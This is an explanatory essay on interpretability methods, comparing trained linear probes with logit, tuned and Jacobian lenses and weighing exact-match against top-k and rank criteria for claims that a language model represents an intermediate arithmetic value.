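# How to judge whether a linear probe shows that a language model represents a value

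## How a value is read out of a language model

A linear probe is a linear function that researchers fit to the internal activity of a neural network to predict some property of what the network is processing. In a language model, the property may be grammatical, such as a word's part of speech, or a number that is needed to reach an answer but never appears in the output. Lenses serve the same purpose without training on examples of the property. They convert the internal activity into scores for the words and numbers in the model's vocabulary, so a hidden number that the lens finds appears in a ranked list. Researchers who find the number either way often conclude that the model "represents" it. The strength of that conclusion depends on how they scored the readout and what they mean by "represents."

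The prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" serves as the example throughout this discussion. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) gave it to Claude Opus 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The obvious way to reach the answer, 49, is to add the numbers in brackets to get 21, double that to get 42, and then add 7. We call 21 and 42 intermediate values because they appear in neither the prompt nor the output.

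### The residual stream

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numbers or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. If each visible piece of the prompt is one token, the prompt has twelve, from "calc" to the equals sign. Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position and updates it layer by layer. The blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) studied the largest version of GPT-2, which has 48 layers, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a vector of 1,600 entries at each position.

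The updates are additions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, write the vector after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell), \qquad h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

The attention part moves information between positions. Without it, the vector at the equals sign could not contain any information about 4 or 17. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part transforms the information already at a position. Expanding the recursion gives $h_\ell$ as the token's starting vector plus everything added by the layers up to $\ell$. So what layer 20 adds can stay in the stream until the end even if no later layer uses it.

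A cell is one combination of layer and token position, and GPT-2 would have 48 × 12 = 576 of them on this prompt. At each position the model has access only to that token and the ones before it, so it cannot compute 21 before the sixth token, "17", or 42 before the ninth, "2". If a readout gives 21 at the opening bracket, the result is an artefact or a lucky guess.

After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per vocabulary token. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. A model that gets the sum right gives "49" the highest logit at the equals sign.

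### Trained probes

To train a probe for the bracketed sum, a researcher picks a cell, say layer 30 at the equals sign, and runs the model on a few thousand prompts that differ only in their numbers. Each run yields one vector $h$, which the researcher pairs with the correct label. The label is 21 for the prompt above and 15 for a prompt that starts with 6 + 9. The researcher then fits the probe's weights to most of these pairs, leaving the language model unchanged, and tests the probe on the rest.

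In the regression form the probe returns a single number,

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b,$$

where $w$ has as many entries as $h$, and training usually makes the squared difference between $\hat{y}$ and the label as small as possible. With an invented vector of three entries, $h = (2, -1, 3)$, and weights $w = (4, 1, 5)$ and $b = -1.4$, the probe returns 8 − 1 + 15 − 1.4 = 20.6, which rounds to 21.

The classification form has a separate set of weights for each possible value $v$ and returns one score per value,

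$$s_v = w_v \cdot h + b_v,$$

which softmax again turns into probabilities. Barez and colleagues cover both with one formula, $g(Wh + b)$, where $g$ does nothing in regression and is the softmax in classification.

A regression probe works only if larger sums lie further along one direction in the model's vector space. A classification probe doesn't require this, but it has many more weights to fit. For a hundred possible values and GPT-2's 1,600-entry vectors, it has 160,100 weights, against 1,601 for regression. It also learns nothing useful about values missing from its training examples. The two probes' errors also differ, because a regression probe ranks values only by their distance from its output. If it returns 20.6, its next-best candidates after 21 are 20 and 22, whereas a classification probe's second choice can be any value.

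### Lenses

The oldest lens dates from 2020, when nostalgebraist applied GPT-2's own output step to the vectors of its intermediate layers. In the notation above this logit lens is

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) explains that the model's output comes from $h_\ell$ plus the sum of all later updates, and that the logit lens sets this sum to zero. The lens therefore gives the token the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing. This prediction is meaningful only if layer $\ell$ already arranges its information the way the last layer does, and it might not. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a model could rotate its vectors at every layer without losing information, and the lens would return nonsense.

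The tuned lens tries to repair this with a learned correction for each layer, a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big).$$

Belrose and colleagues train the correction without labels such as 21. They fit it so that the lens's distribution $q$ comes close to the model's own final distribution $p$, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\sum_v p_v \log (p_v/q_v)$. They chose this target because a probe trained on correct answers can learn things the model never learned, whereas training a lens to imitate the model's output does not reward this. The choice has a drawback for reading intermediate values. At the equals sign, nearly all of $p$ is on "49", so the divergence is roughly $-\log q_{49}$, and any probability that the lens gives to "21" counts as error.

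The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues published in July 2026, changed what the correction approximates: it stands for the average effect of an activation on everything the model may output, now or later, instead of a best guess at the next token. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the change in the $i$-th number of the final vector for a small change in the $j$-th number of the intermediate one. Gurnee and colleagues compute such tables on a thousand prompts of general text, for every position $t$ and every position $t'$ from $t$ onwards, and average them:

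$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{JacobianLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The averaging matters because the derivatives on a single prompt reflect both an activation's general tendency to bring up a word and how the activation is used in that particular prompt. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

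A toy case with two-entry vectors shows the difference. Suppose the first entry sets the score for the token "21" in the last layer and the second sets the score for "of", but layer 20 stores these two quantities in the opposite order. If the vector at layer 20 is (0.2, 3), the logit lens gives "21" a score of 0.2 and "of" a score of 3, so it ranks "of" first. If the later layers on average swap the two entries, $J_{20}$ is the matrix that swaps them. The transported vector is then (3, 0.2), and "21" ranks first. Real layers do far more than reorder entries, and they act non-linearly, so $J_\ell$ is only a rough approximation of them. Even so, the lens that uses $J_\ell$ showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers of Claude Opus 4.5.

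For all their different origins, lenses and trained probes are close relatives. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes out the final normalisation, in the common RMS variety, as $\Gamma z / r(z)$: a learned gain $\Gamma$ for each entry, and division by the vector's overall size $r(z)$. If $u_v$ is the row of $W_U$ for token $v$, the token's score before the softmax is

$$s_v = \frac{d_v \cdot h_\ell}{r(J_\ell h_\ell)}, \qquad d_v = J_\ell^{\top}\,\Gamma^{\top} u_v.$$

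The divisor is the same for every token and the softmax preserves order, so the ranking depends only on $d_v \cdot h_\ell$. For ranking tokens, the Jacobian lens is therefore a linear classification probe with one direction per vocabulary token, and its weights come from the model rather than labels.

A lens has directions only for single tokens, so if the tokenizer splits 21 into "2" and "1", the lens has no direction for 21. A trained probe can use any label the researcher chooses. However, as *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, points out, a researcher must decide what to look for before training a linear probe, which isn't necessary with a lens.

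### Exact match, top-k and rank

Suppose a lens at one cell above the equals sign ranks the following five tokens highest. The numbers are invented.

| Token | Probability | Rank in the whole vocabulary | Rank among numeric tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| answer | 0.24 | 1 | – |
| 42 | 0.19 | 2 | 1 |
| 21 | 0.15 | 3 | 2 |
| 22 | 0.06 | 4 | 3 |
| 49 | 0.04 | 5 | 4 |

The target value is the number the readout should recover, here 21, and the candidate set $C$ is the collection of values or tokens that compete with it. The rank of a target $y$ is one more than the number of candidates that score higher:

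$$\mathrm{rank}(y) = 1 + \#\{v \in C : s_v > s_y\}.$$

A top-$k$ criterion requires a rank of at most $k$, and exact match is the case $k = 1$. In the whole vocabulary, 21 has rank 3, so it passes top-3 and top-5 but fails exact match and top-2. Restricting the candidates to numeric tokens leaves the activation unchanged but moves 21 up to rank 2, so it also passes top-2. The same restriction makes the target 42 pass exact match, which it fails against the whole vocabulary.

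*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), a study of arithmetic that models carry out over meaningless filler tokens, uses both criteria. In its heatmaps, an example counts as a success when the top numeric token equals the target. In its summary scores for numbers, the target only has to be among the top two numeric tokens. The full vocabulary has about 129,000 entries, so the restriction to numbers excludes most of the competing tokens.

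A researcher summarizes the results over many prompts by reporting either the share that meets the criterion or some average of the ranks. If the target ranks 1, 2, 3 and 40 on four prompts, exact match gives 25%, top-2 gives 50% and top-5 gives 75%. The median rank is 2.5, but the mean rank is 11.5 because of the single rank of 40.

Researchers must also choose which cells to score. *interpreting GPT* prints the top guess in every cell of a grid, calls this view "reductive", and adds a second grid of ranks. Those ranks are for the model's own final guess, which always has rank 1 at the last layer, whereas a correct intermediate value may never reach rank 1. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such tools for non-experts, still describes the usual display as a heatmap with the most probable token and one number per cell, which may be a probability, a rank or an entropy. In a grid of 576 cells,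 a researcher may name one cell in advance, count a success wherever the target appears, or add up the scores over many cells and rank the totals, as Brauer and colleagues do in their decoding method. A match in any of 576 cells is much easier to get than a match in a cell named beforehand.

### What "the model represents 21" can mean

The weakest claim is that 21 can be decoded, meaning that some function, however complicated, recovers it from the activation on prompts that weren't used to fit the function. A flexible enough function can meet this standard by doing the addition itself, as long as the activation holds 4 and 17 in any readable form. By the same standard, the text of the prompt also represents 21, since 21 can be calculated from it.

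A stricter claim is that 21 can be decoded linearly, by a probe of the kind defined above. This matters because attention and MLP parts both begin by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix, so later layers can directly pick up a value that lies along a fixed direction. But models need not store everything this way, and Barez and colleagues regard the linear representation hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. If a model stored numbers as positions on a clock face, for example, a regression probe would fail because no single direction runs from small to large all the way round. A classification probe could still succeed, because a straight line can separate any one point on a circle from the rest. Whether a value is linearly decodable therefore depends on the type of linear probe, and a failed probe is poor evidence that the value is absent.

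Neither claim covers where the number came from. The model computed 21 only if some layer combined 4 and 17 and wrote their sum into the residual stream. A linear probe can return 21 even if no layer did this, because the probe can add the two numbers itself when 4 lies along one direction and 17 along another. A correct final answer doesn't show that the model computed 21 either. The model could double both numbers first to get 8 and 34, then add them and 7 to reach 49 without ever forming 21.

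The last claim is that the model uses 21, meaning that later layers take up the value and the answer depends on it. Because the stream is additive, a decodable value may be what Barez and colleagues call "leftover" information from earlier processing. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, likewise distinguish all the information that can be decoded from a system from the part that its downstream computations use. The same caution applies to lenses, even the one that Gurnee and colleagues built from causal derivatives, because those derivatives are averaged over other prompts. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) therefore treats that lens's output as a descriptive readout and not as evidence of causal use.

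Hu and colleagues also distinguish two aspects of use, causal relevance and causal role. If damaging an activation turns the answer 49 into gibberish, the activation was relevant to the answer, but it might have carried the instruction to calculate or the format of the reply. To show that it served as the bracketed sum, a researcher has to predict what should change and by how much.

Linear decodability implies decodability, but none of the other claims implies another. A model can compute 21 and then reach its answer by another route, and it can use a value that it stores in a form no linear probe will find. Anyone who reports that a model represents 21 should say which of these claims they mean.

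### Four standards of proof

Researchers judge such reports by one or more of four standards. Under exact match, the readout counts as correct only if 21 is the highest-scoring candidate. Under a top-k or rank criterion, it counts if 21 ranks above a cutoff that the researcher sets. With a shuffled control, the readout must score better than it does after the researcher randomly reassigns the values among the prompts. Selectivity is a variant of this comparison that measures how much better a probe scores than one trained on arbitrary labels. With an intervention, the researcher edits the activation and checks that the answer changes as predicted, so replacing 21 with 31 should change the answer from 49 to 69.

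## The case for requiring an exact match

The argument for requiring an exact match starts from the fact that, in arithmetic, a small error in an intermediate value changes the answer. In the running example, a bracketed sum of 21 gives 49, but 20 would give 47 and 22 would give 51. An activation that leaves 20, 21 and 22 equally likely can't explain why the model gets the answer right. On the strict view, a good readout of a model that has computed 21 should therefore return 21. A list that merely contains 21 suggests that the readout is poor or that the model hasn't narrowed the sum to one value.

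Requiring an exact match also fixes k at 1, which prevents a researcher from looking at the ranks and then picking a k that makes the result look good. The chance rate is low and easy to state. With $|C|$ equally common candidates, a blind guess is right with probability $1/|C|$, which is 10% for ten digits and about 3.6% for 28 possible sums. If some labels are more common than others, the baseline is the share of the most common label, because a probe could return that label every time. For a wide range of integers, the chance rate is close to zero. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) describes probes that recover integers from the vectors models assign to number tokens. The probes were almost always very accurate on the real vectors, and their accuracy was 0 on random vectors and on vectors reassigned at random among the numbers.

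Looser scores can make a readout look much more precise than it is. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) fitted regression probes to LLaMA-2 and Mistral models to predict the base-2 logarithm of each number in addition problems, using numbers of two to ten digits. At every layer, predictions correlated strongly with true values, but fewer than half were within 1% of the true number, and even that margin includes eleven whole numbers when the true number is 580.

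Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, found the same gap with a similar probe. On synthetic prompts with numbers of two to nine digits, its predictions for Mistral-7B had an $R^2$ above 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit. $R^2$ compares the errors with the spread of the targets, which here span eight orders of magnitude, so even a coarse probe scores well. The median error was still about 2.3%. A prediction rounds to 21 if it is within 2.4% of 21, so a probe with that median error would get 21 right about half the time. For 580 the tolerance is 0.09%, and if the errors follow a bell curve, the probe would be right about one time in fifty. Across the seven open models in the study, comparing the probe's estimates for two numbers was no better than chance at picking the larger one when the numbers were within about 15% of each other.

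### How a probe turns an activation into a digit

A low exact-match score can also be due to the probe. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, compared four kinds of probe on Gemma 2 2B IT, a small Google model with 26 layers. They gave it addition problems such as 327 + 471 and read the residual stream at the equals sign, just before the answer. Gemma's tokenizer splits numbers into digits, so the probes' target was only the first digit of the three-digit sum. They trained the probes on 70% of 800 problems and tested them on the rest. Two three-digit numbers add up to at least 200, so the first digit is always between 2 and 9. The sample was balanced across these eight digits, so a probe that always returned the same one would be right about one time in eight.

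The regression probe rounds its output to the nearest whole number, and the logistic probe, a linear classification probe, returns the highest-scoring of the ten digits. The MLP probe also picks the highest of ten scores, but it first passes the activation through a hidden layer of 512 units, so it isn't linear. The circular probe computes two numbers from the activation, treats them as the coordinates of a point, and converts the point's angle into a digit:

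$$\theta = \mathrm{atan2}(w_1 \cdot h,\; w_2 \cdot h), \qquad \hat{y} = \frac{10\,\theta}{2\pi}.$$

Each digit gets 36 of the circle's 360 degrees. An angle of 75° gives 2.08, which is closest to 2.

Sun and colleagues repeated the test on word problems that the model solved step by step, first with the steps written as equations and then with the steps written in free prose. The table gives accuracy for the digit the model went on to write.

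| Probe | Plain sums | Steps written as equations | Steps in free prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | low at every layer | low | 3.1% |
| Circular | about 92% | about 85% | 66.3% |
| Logistic | about 92% | about 92% | 87.0% |
| MLP | about 92% | about 92% | 85.5% |

The last column is a harder test, because the team trained those probes on plain addition and applied them to prose without retraining. The seven-point gap between the circular and logistic probes in the middle column is weak evidence about which is better, because it amounts to about ten of the roughly 137 steps in the test set. The failure of regression is too large and too consistent to be noise.

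The arrangement of the digits explains much of it. In deep layers, Sun and colleagues found that activations with different first digits formed a rough circle, like the clock face in the first section. Suppose the digits 0 to 9 sit evenly around a perfect circle, without noise, and a researcher fits the best regression probe to the two coordinates. The probe returns 3.5 for both 0 and 4, 5.5 for both 5 and 9, 1.3 for 2, and 7.7 for 7. After rounding, it gets only one of the ten digits right, either 4 or 5 depending on how halves are rounded. Its outputs still have a correlation of 0.80 with the true digits. A logistic probe gets all ten right from the same two coordinates.

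Rounding causes errors even when the target lies along a line. A regression probe is trained to be close on average, but under exact match an output of 20.4 rounds to 20 and counts as wrong when the target is 21. The probe can also return 12 or −1 when the target is a digit, so it can do worse than guessing.

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that regression worked fairly well, but less well than classification. They studied the carry into each column when Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model, adds three ten-digit numbers. They defined a "carry potential" as the sum of everything to the right of a column, expressed in units of that column. For the hundreds column of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the potential is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Dropping the fraction gives the actual carry, 1. At the last layer, rounding down a regression probe's estimate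 of the potential gave the right carry in 92.08% of cases, while a classifier trained directly on the carry was right in 96.84%.

One would expect this difference from a cutoff. If the true potential is 1.5, the regression probe can be off by 0.4 and still give a carry of 1. If the true potential is 1.98, overestimating it by 0.03 gives a carry of 2. A regression probe's exact-match score therefore depends on both its precision and how many test cases lie near a cutoff.

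### How near 100% is near enough

Exact match determines whether a single example counts as a success. A claim about a model also needs a standard for the whole test set. *Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) sets a demanding one, under which a model has formed a clear and stable representation at a layer when a linear classification probe scores at or near 100% on held-out problems. By this standard, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct represents the sum of two numbers from layer 19 of 32 onwards. Probes that detect whether a column produces a carry also reach nearly 100% by that layer.

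An accuracy threshold restores some of the freedom that fixing k removed, because "near" has no fixed meaning. Wen and colleagues trained one probe on the correct digit and another on the digit the model wrote. At the last layer of Qwen3-4B, the first scored 94.85% and the second 98.81%, so only the second would pass a 95% cutoff.

The choice of labels matters even more. Yan trained the sum probes on narrow ranges such as 500 to 509, with 400 problems for each sum. This guards against probes that succeed by estimating the rough size of the answer. But all ten sums in a range share their first two digits, so a probe that recovers only the last digit can score 100%. The result is strong evidence that the last digit is linearly decodable at layer 19, but much weaker evidence that the whole sum is.

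Yan also trained probes for the hundreds, tens and units digits of three-digit sums in general, and these became reliably accurate only after about layer 28. Yan interprets the delay as a sign that the model breaks the result into digits at a later stage. Limited data may explain part of the delay, since the digit probes had only 800 training problems, while each range of sums supplied 3,200.

Both studies also scored the logit lens by exact match, and it lagged well behind the trained probes. On 1,000 problems with three-digit sums, Yan recorded the first layer at which the lens ranked the correct sum first. This was never before layer 23 and was most often layer 30 (45.4% of problems). In Wen and colleagues' experiments, linear probes recovered the correct digit more than 90% of the time between layers 24 and 29, while the lens's accuracy stayed low until about layer 30.

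Wen and colleagues conclude that the model has already computed the digit in these layers but stores it in directions that don't yet match the output vocabulary. The probe's success is consistent with this, provided the probe isn't doing part of the addition itself. In any case, with k at 1 throughout, a researcher who used only the logit lens would have dated the digit's appearance about six layers too late. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) allows for such failures by treating the accuracy of its best probes as a lower bound on the accuracy of the model's own number representations.

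### Correct values that exact match misses

A lens often ranks the token the model is about to write above the target. If the next token is "answer" or an equals sign, that token may well come first even though 21 is also present. *PatchLens* warns that information the model relies on later may not appear as a top-ranked token. *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) studies an extreme case, a model that writes meaningless filler tokens in place of its reasoning steps. When the filler token ranked first, the researchers searched the lower-ranked candidates for the missing steps. Exact match over the full vocabulary would have counted every such position as a failure, even if the missing step ranked second.

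Another problem is that exact match treats 20 and 90 as equally wrong when the target is 21. Near misses are common in models' own arithmetic. Of the 705 errors that Wen and colleagues counted at the fifth digit of the answer, 657 (about 93%) were off by exactly one. If the model has arrived at the wrong digit, it is correct to score a mismatch with the right one. But if the readout is slightly noisy, the score doesn't show how close it came.

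Allowing an error of one in the value wouldn't solve this, because which numbers count as close depends on how the model stores them. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, asked Llama 3 8B to add several numbers at once. About 80% of its wrong answers differed from the right one in a single digit, often not the last. For a sum of 833, errors such as 823 or 633 were more likely than 831 or 834. An error of one in the tens digit changes the value by ten, so it would still fail a test that allows an error of one.

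The readout may also produce the right content in another form, such as "twenty-one" instead of "21". This matters most for models that work in several languages. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, reports that in the last ten layers the logit lens shows fragments, in Roman letters, of words that the model then writes in another script. If the target is the Hindi word for 21 in Hindi script, the lens might show the opening letters of "ikkis", the same word in Roman letters, and an exact-match test would count that as a failure. The study treats these fragments as a sign of what can be decoded, not as direct causal evidence.

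Numbers split over several tokens can make a test too strict or too lenient. With a lens, a value such as 471 can never pass if the tokenizer splits it. Scoring only the first digit avoids this but makes the test much weaker, because a correct "4" fits every sum from 400 to 499. The first digit was a reasonable choice for Sun and colleagues, who wanted to detect the model's mistakes, because all but one of the 3,329 wrong answers in about 320,000 sums had the wrong hundreds digit. But their 92% is an accuracy for hundreds digits and shouldn't be quoted as an accuracy for sums. The same exact-match rule can also test different things in different models, because Llama 3 has a single token for every number from 0 to 999, whereas Mistral 7B uses one token per digit.

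### Narrowing the candidates or repairing the probe

Defenders of the strict view can accept all these cases and still keep k at 1. A researcher can exclude ordinary words from the candidate set if they outrank the target, and can count "21" and "twenty-one" as one candidate.

The heatmaps by Brauer and colleagues show the benefit of considering only numeric tokens as candidates. One set of problems required DeepSeek V3 to find two intermediate numbers and add them. When the model got such a problem wrong without filler tokens, the lens still detected the two numbers to some extent but not their sum, which suggests that the addition failed. A looser criterion might have made this contrast less clear by counting cases in which the correct sum ranked near the top but not first.

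The best example of repairing the probe comes from Levy and Geva. They first tried to read whole numbers up to 2,000 from a single circle, and under 1% of the readings were exactly right in either Llama 3 8B or Mistral 7B. They then trained a separate circular probe for each digit. Each probe learns to map the activation to the point

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi t}{10},\; \sin\frac{2\pi t}{10}\right)$$

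for a digit $t$. The number 21 becomes an angle of 72° for the 2 and 36° for the 1, and joining the two digits gives the value. With this change, all the digits were right in 91% of cases for Llama and 92% for Mistral, averaged over layers from the third onwards. The 200 test numbers were ones the probes hadn't seen in training.

The improvement makes sense geometrically. With 2,000 numbers on one circle, neighbours are 0.18° apart, so the reading must be accurate to within 0.09°. A digit's angle can be off by almost 18° and still give the right digit. Numbers up to 2,000 have at most four digits, so about 98% accuracy per digit is enough for 91% overall if the errors are independent.

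Levy and Geva tried fifteen number bases, and most stayed below about 20%. Base 10's lead over them is so large that it is very unlikely to come from picking the best of fifteen. A more serious limit is that these probes read numbers that were already in the prompt. Such numbers are a good test of a probe's design, because nobody doubts that the model received them, but the model may not store a number it has computed, such as 21, in the same form.

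These remedies have drawbacks. A smaller candidate set raises the chance of a lucky match, and a researcher who keeps redesigning the probe until it succeeds has replaced the choice of k with several other choices. The case for requiring an exact match is strongest when the researcher chooses the candidates and the probe using one set of problems and tests them on another.

Neither remedy helps when the target competes with another number that the computation requires. In the invented readout from the first section, restricting the candidates to numbers removed "answer" but left 42 ranked above 21. Both are correct intermediate values, but exact match can accept only one at that cell.

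## The case for top-k and rank criteria

A top-2 criterion accepts both 42 and 21 in that readout. The case for leniency is that the model may need several pieces of information at a cell at once. If a value ranks fifth, the model may also need the four ranked above it.

Measurements on Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest that many tokens compete for the top rank. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues approximated the model's activations as sums of the Jacobian lens's token directions. In the middle layers, a median of about 25 directions improved the fit more than random ones would. This overstates the number of separate ideas, since several related words may stand for one. Still, exact match over the whole vocabulary can count only one of the 25 tokens as correct.

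Words from unrelated topics can also appear in the same cell. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to copy a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly while concentrating on citrus fruits and farm animals. At the token "ook", in the middle of "crookedly", fruit words and animal words alternated down the lens's list. When one topic was in the top ten at a token, the other was also in the top ten 46% of the time. The figure was 53% in a control that took the second topic's readout from a different prompt, so the two topics barely interfered with each other.

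When the model had to evaluate 3² − 2 instead of thinking about animals, the answer and the fruit words appeared in the same top ten only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in the control. A computed number seems to push unrelated content out of the top ten, which weakens the crowding argument for numbers. The experiment didn't test two values from the same calculation, such as 21 and 42, so the argument still applies to them.

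A lenient top-k criterion also brings back the problem of near misses when the value is a number. In another task, the model silently counted the characters in a 40-character line, and the lens showed "forty" along with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". A k large enough to include all of these would accept 39 as well as 40. A top-k result for a number is therefore much more convincing if the researcher also reports how neighbouring numbers ranked.

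### Following a value through the layers

Ranks also carry information in cells where exact match records only failures. Suppose the rank of 21 at four successive layers is 3,000, 200, 6 and 1. Exact match records three failures and then a success, so the value seems to appear suddenly at the fourth layer.

Gurnee and colleagues plotted such ranks for the running example at the last token position in Claude Opus 4.5, numbering layers from 0 to 100 by depth. Through roughly the first third of the model, 21, 42 and 49 are all far down the list. The three values then climb together until about layer 71, where they separate in the order the calculation requires. 21 reaches rank 1 first, 42 follows about eight layers later, and 49 reaches it only in the final layers. In a separate test, replacing each value at one layer at a time changed the answer at matching depths.

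The order is stronger evidence than the size of the gaps. The team sampled 25 layers, about four points apart on their scale, so a gap of eight points is only about two sampled layers.

The climb before layer 71 may reflect the model gradually settling on each value, and some evidence supports this. When the team broke down Sonnet 4.5's activations on the same calculation into token directions, they found "twent", 26 and 29 alongside 21. They suggest that a near miss may appear while a value is still forming and be replaced by the value itself a few layers later.

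But 49 climbs at the same time as 21, and a model that follows the obvious route can't have computed 49 before 42. A simpler explanation is that numbers in general move up the list once the model has recognised a sum. Gurnee and colleagues saw a similar effect with words. They gave the model lists of 80 words and counted a word as present if it reached the top 25 at any middle layer. When the words were unrelated, about six of the words already read were present at any given comma. When the words all came from one category, nearly all 80 were present after the model had read the first few, including ones it hadn't read yet. The team concluded that the model was representing the category.

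In the same way, a rank of 300 for 49 may mean only that the model ranks numbers highly in general. One could check this by plotting the rank of a number not used in the calculation, such as 38, on the same chart. Only the amount by which 49 climbs more than 38 would be evidence about 49 in particular.

### Four summaries of the same ranks

The median rank, the middle value of the sorted list, is one way to summarise the ranks $r_1, \dots, r_n$ from many prompts. Two other scores start from the reciprocal rank of each example, $1/r$, or its log rank, $\log_{10} r$. Researchers usually average these over examples:

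$$\mathrm{MRR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{r_i}, \qquad \mathrm{MLR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_{10} r_i.$$

A high mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is good, and a low mean log rank (MLR) is good.

The fourth summary uses every $k$ up to some limit $K$. Let pass@$k$ be the share of examples with a rank of at most $k$. Plotting it against $\log k$ gives a curve that rises in steps, and dividing the area under the curve by $\log K$ gives a score of 1 to a readout that always ranks the target first:

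$$\mathrm{AUC}_K = \frac{1}{\log K}\int_1^K \mathrm{pass@}k \; d(\log k) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\min(\log r_i,\, \log K)}{\log K}.$$

The right-hand side follows because an example with rank $r$ adds to the curve only from $\log r$ onwards. The area therefore decreases linearly with the mean log rank, where every rank worse than $K$ is counted as $K$.

In an invented example with ten prompts, readout A gives the ranks 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 10,000. Readout B gives 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 and 5.

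| Score | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 50% | 0% | A |
| Top-5 | 90% | 100% | B |
| Median rank | 1.5 | 3 | A |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.658 | 0.345 | A |
| Mean log rank | 0.57 | 0.48 | B |
| Area up to K = 100 | 0.82 | 0.76 | A |
| Area up to K = 10,000 | 0.86 | 0.88 | B |

A's single bad rank causes most of the disagreement. The median ignores its size. The mean reciprocal rank nearly ignores it too, because a fall from 1 to 2 lowers the score about as much as a fall from 2 to 10,000, so it behaves much like exact match. On the log scale, the first fall adds 0.3 and the second adds 3.7, so one very bad rank outweighs several small advantages. If the outlier were 100 instead of 10,000, A's mean log rank would drop to 0.37 and A would win on that measure too. The area has the same weakness, though less visibly, since A wins for limits below about 1,200 and B wins above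 that.

None of these scores is right for every question. Pass@$k$ at a realistic $k$, or the median rank, is enough to judge how often a readout would show a reader the value. A log scale is better for measuring how much information the readout carries about the value, because a move from rank 10,000 to rank 100 is real progress but barely changes the mean reciprocal rank.

Researchers often also combine ranks within each example. Gurnee and colleagues looked for "sorry", "loss", "grief" and "sympathy" in nine prompts where a user mentions a bereavement while asking for practical help. At each token, they took the median across the middle layers of the best rank among these words, then kept the best result from any token in the user's message. The median makes the test stricter, because at least one of the words has to rank high in about half the layers, but keeping the best token makes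 it more lenient, because a single token can determine the result for the whole message.

### A comparison of three lenses

The area score comes from an appendix in which Gurnee and colleagues compare the Jacobian lens with the logit lens and the tuned lens. Their six sets of prompts cover multi-hop facts, associations, multilingual prompts, order of operations, poetry and typos. Each prompt has at least one known intermediate concept, a single token that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. For example, the intermediate concept in "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" would be "spider". The team chose one token position per prompt and counted the concept as recovered at $k$ if it ranked in the top $k$ at any layer.

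The Jacobian lens had the largest area on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-hop facts and associations but substantial for the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry. It mostly predicts the next token, which is a full stop or a line break at the positions chosen for those two sets.

On a question whose answer is the colour of Mars, the Jacobian lens ranked "color", then "Mars", then "red" first at successively later layers. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onwards. It sometimes listed "Mars" lower down, so it would get no credit for "Mars" under exact match but some under a top-10 criterion. The logit lens produced fragments such as "vah" before layer 58 and found "Mars" and "red" in the later layers.

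The order is almost reversed when the lenses are judged by how well they predict the model's own next token. The tuned lens is best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens is worse than even the logit lens through most of the model. Gurnee and colleagues don't regard this as a defect, since they want to read intermediate steps rather than the output. Any claim that one lens is better than another therefore has to specify what the lenses are meant to read.

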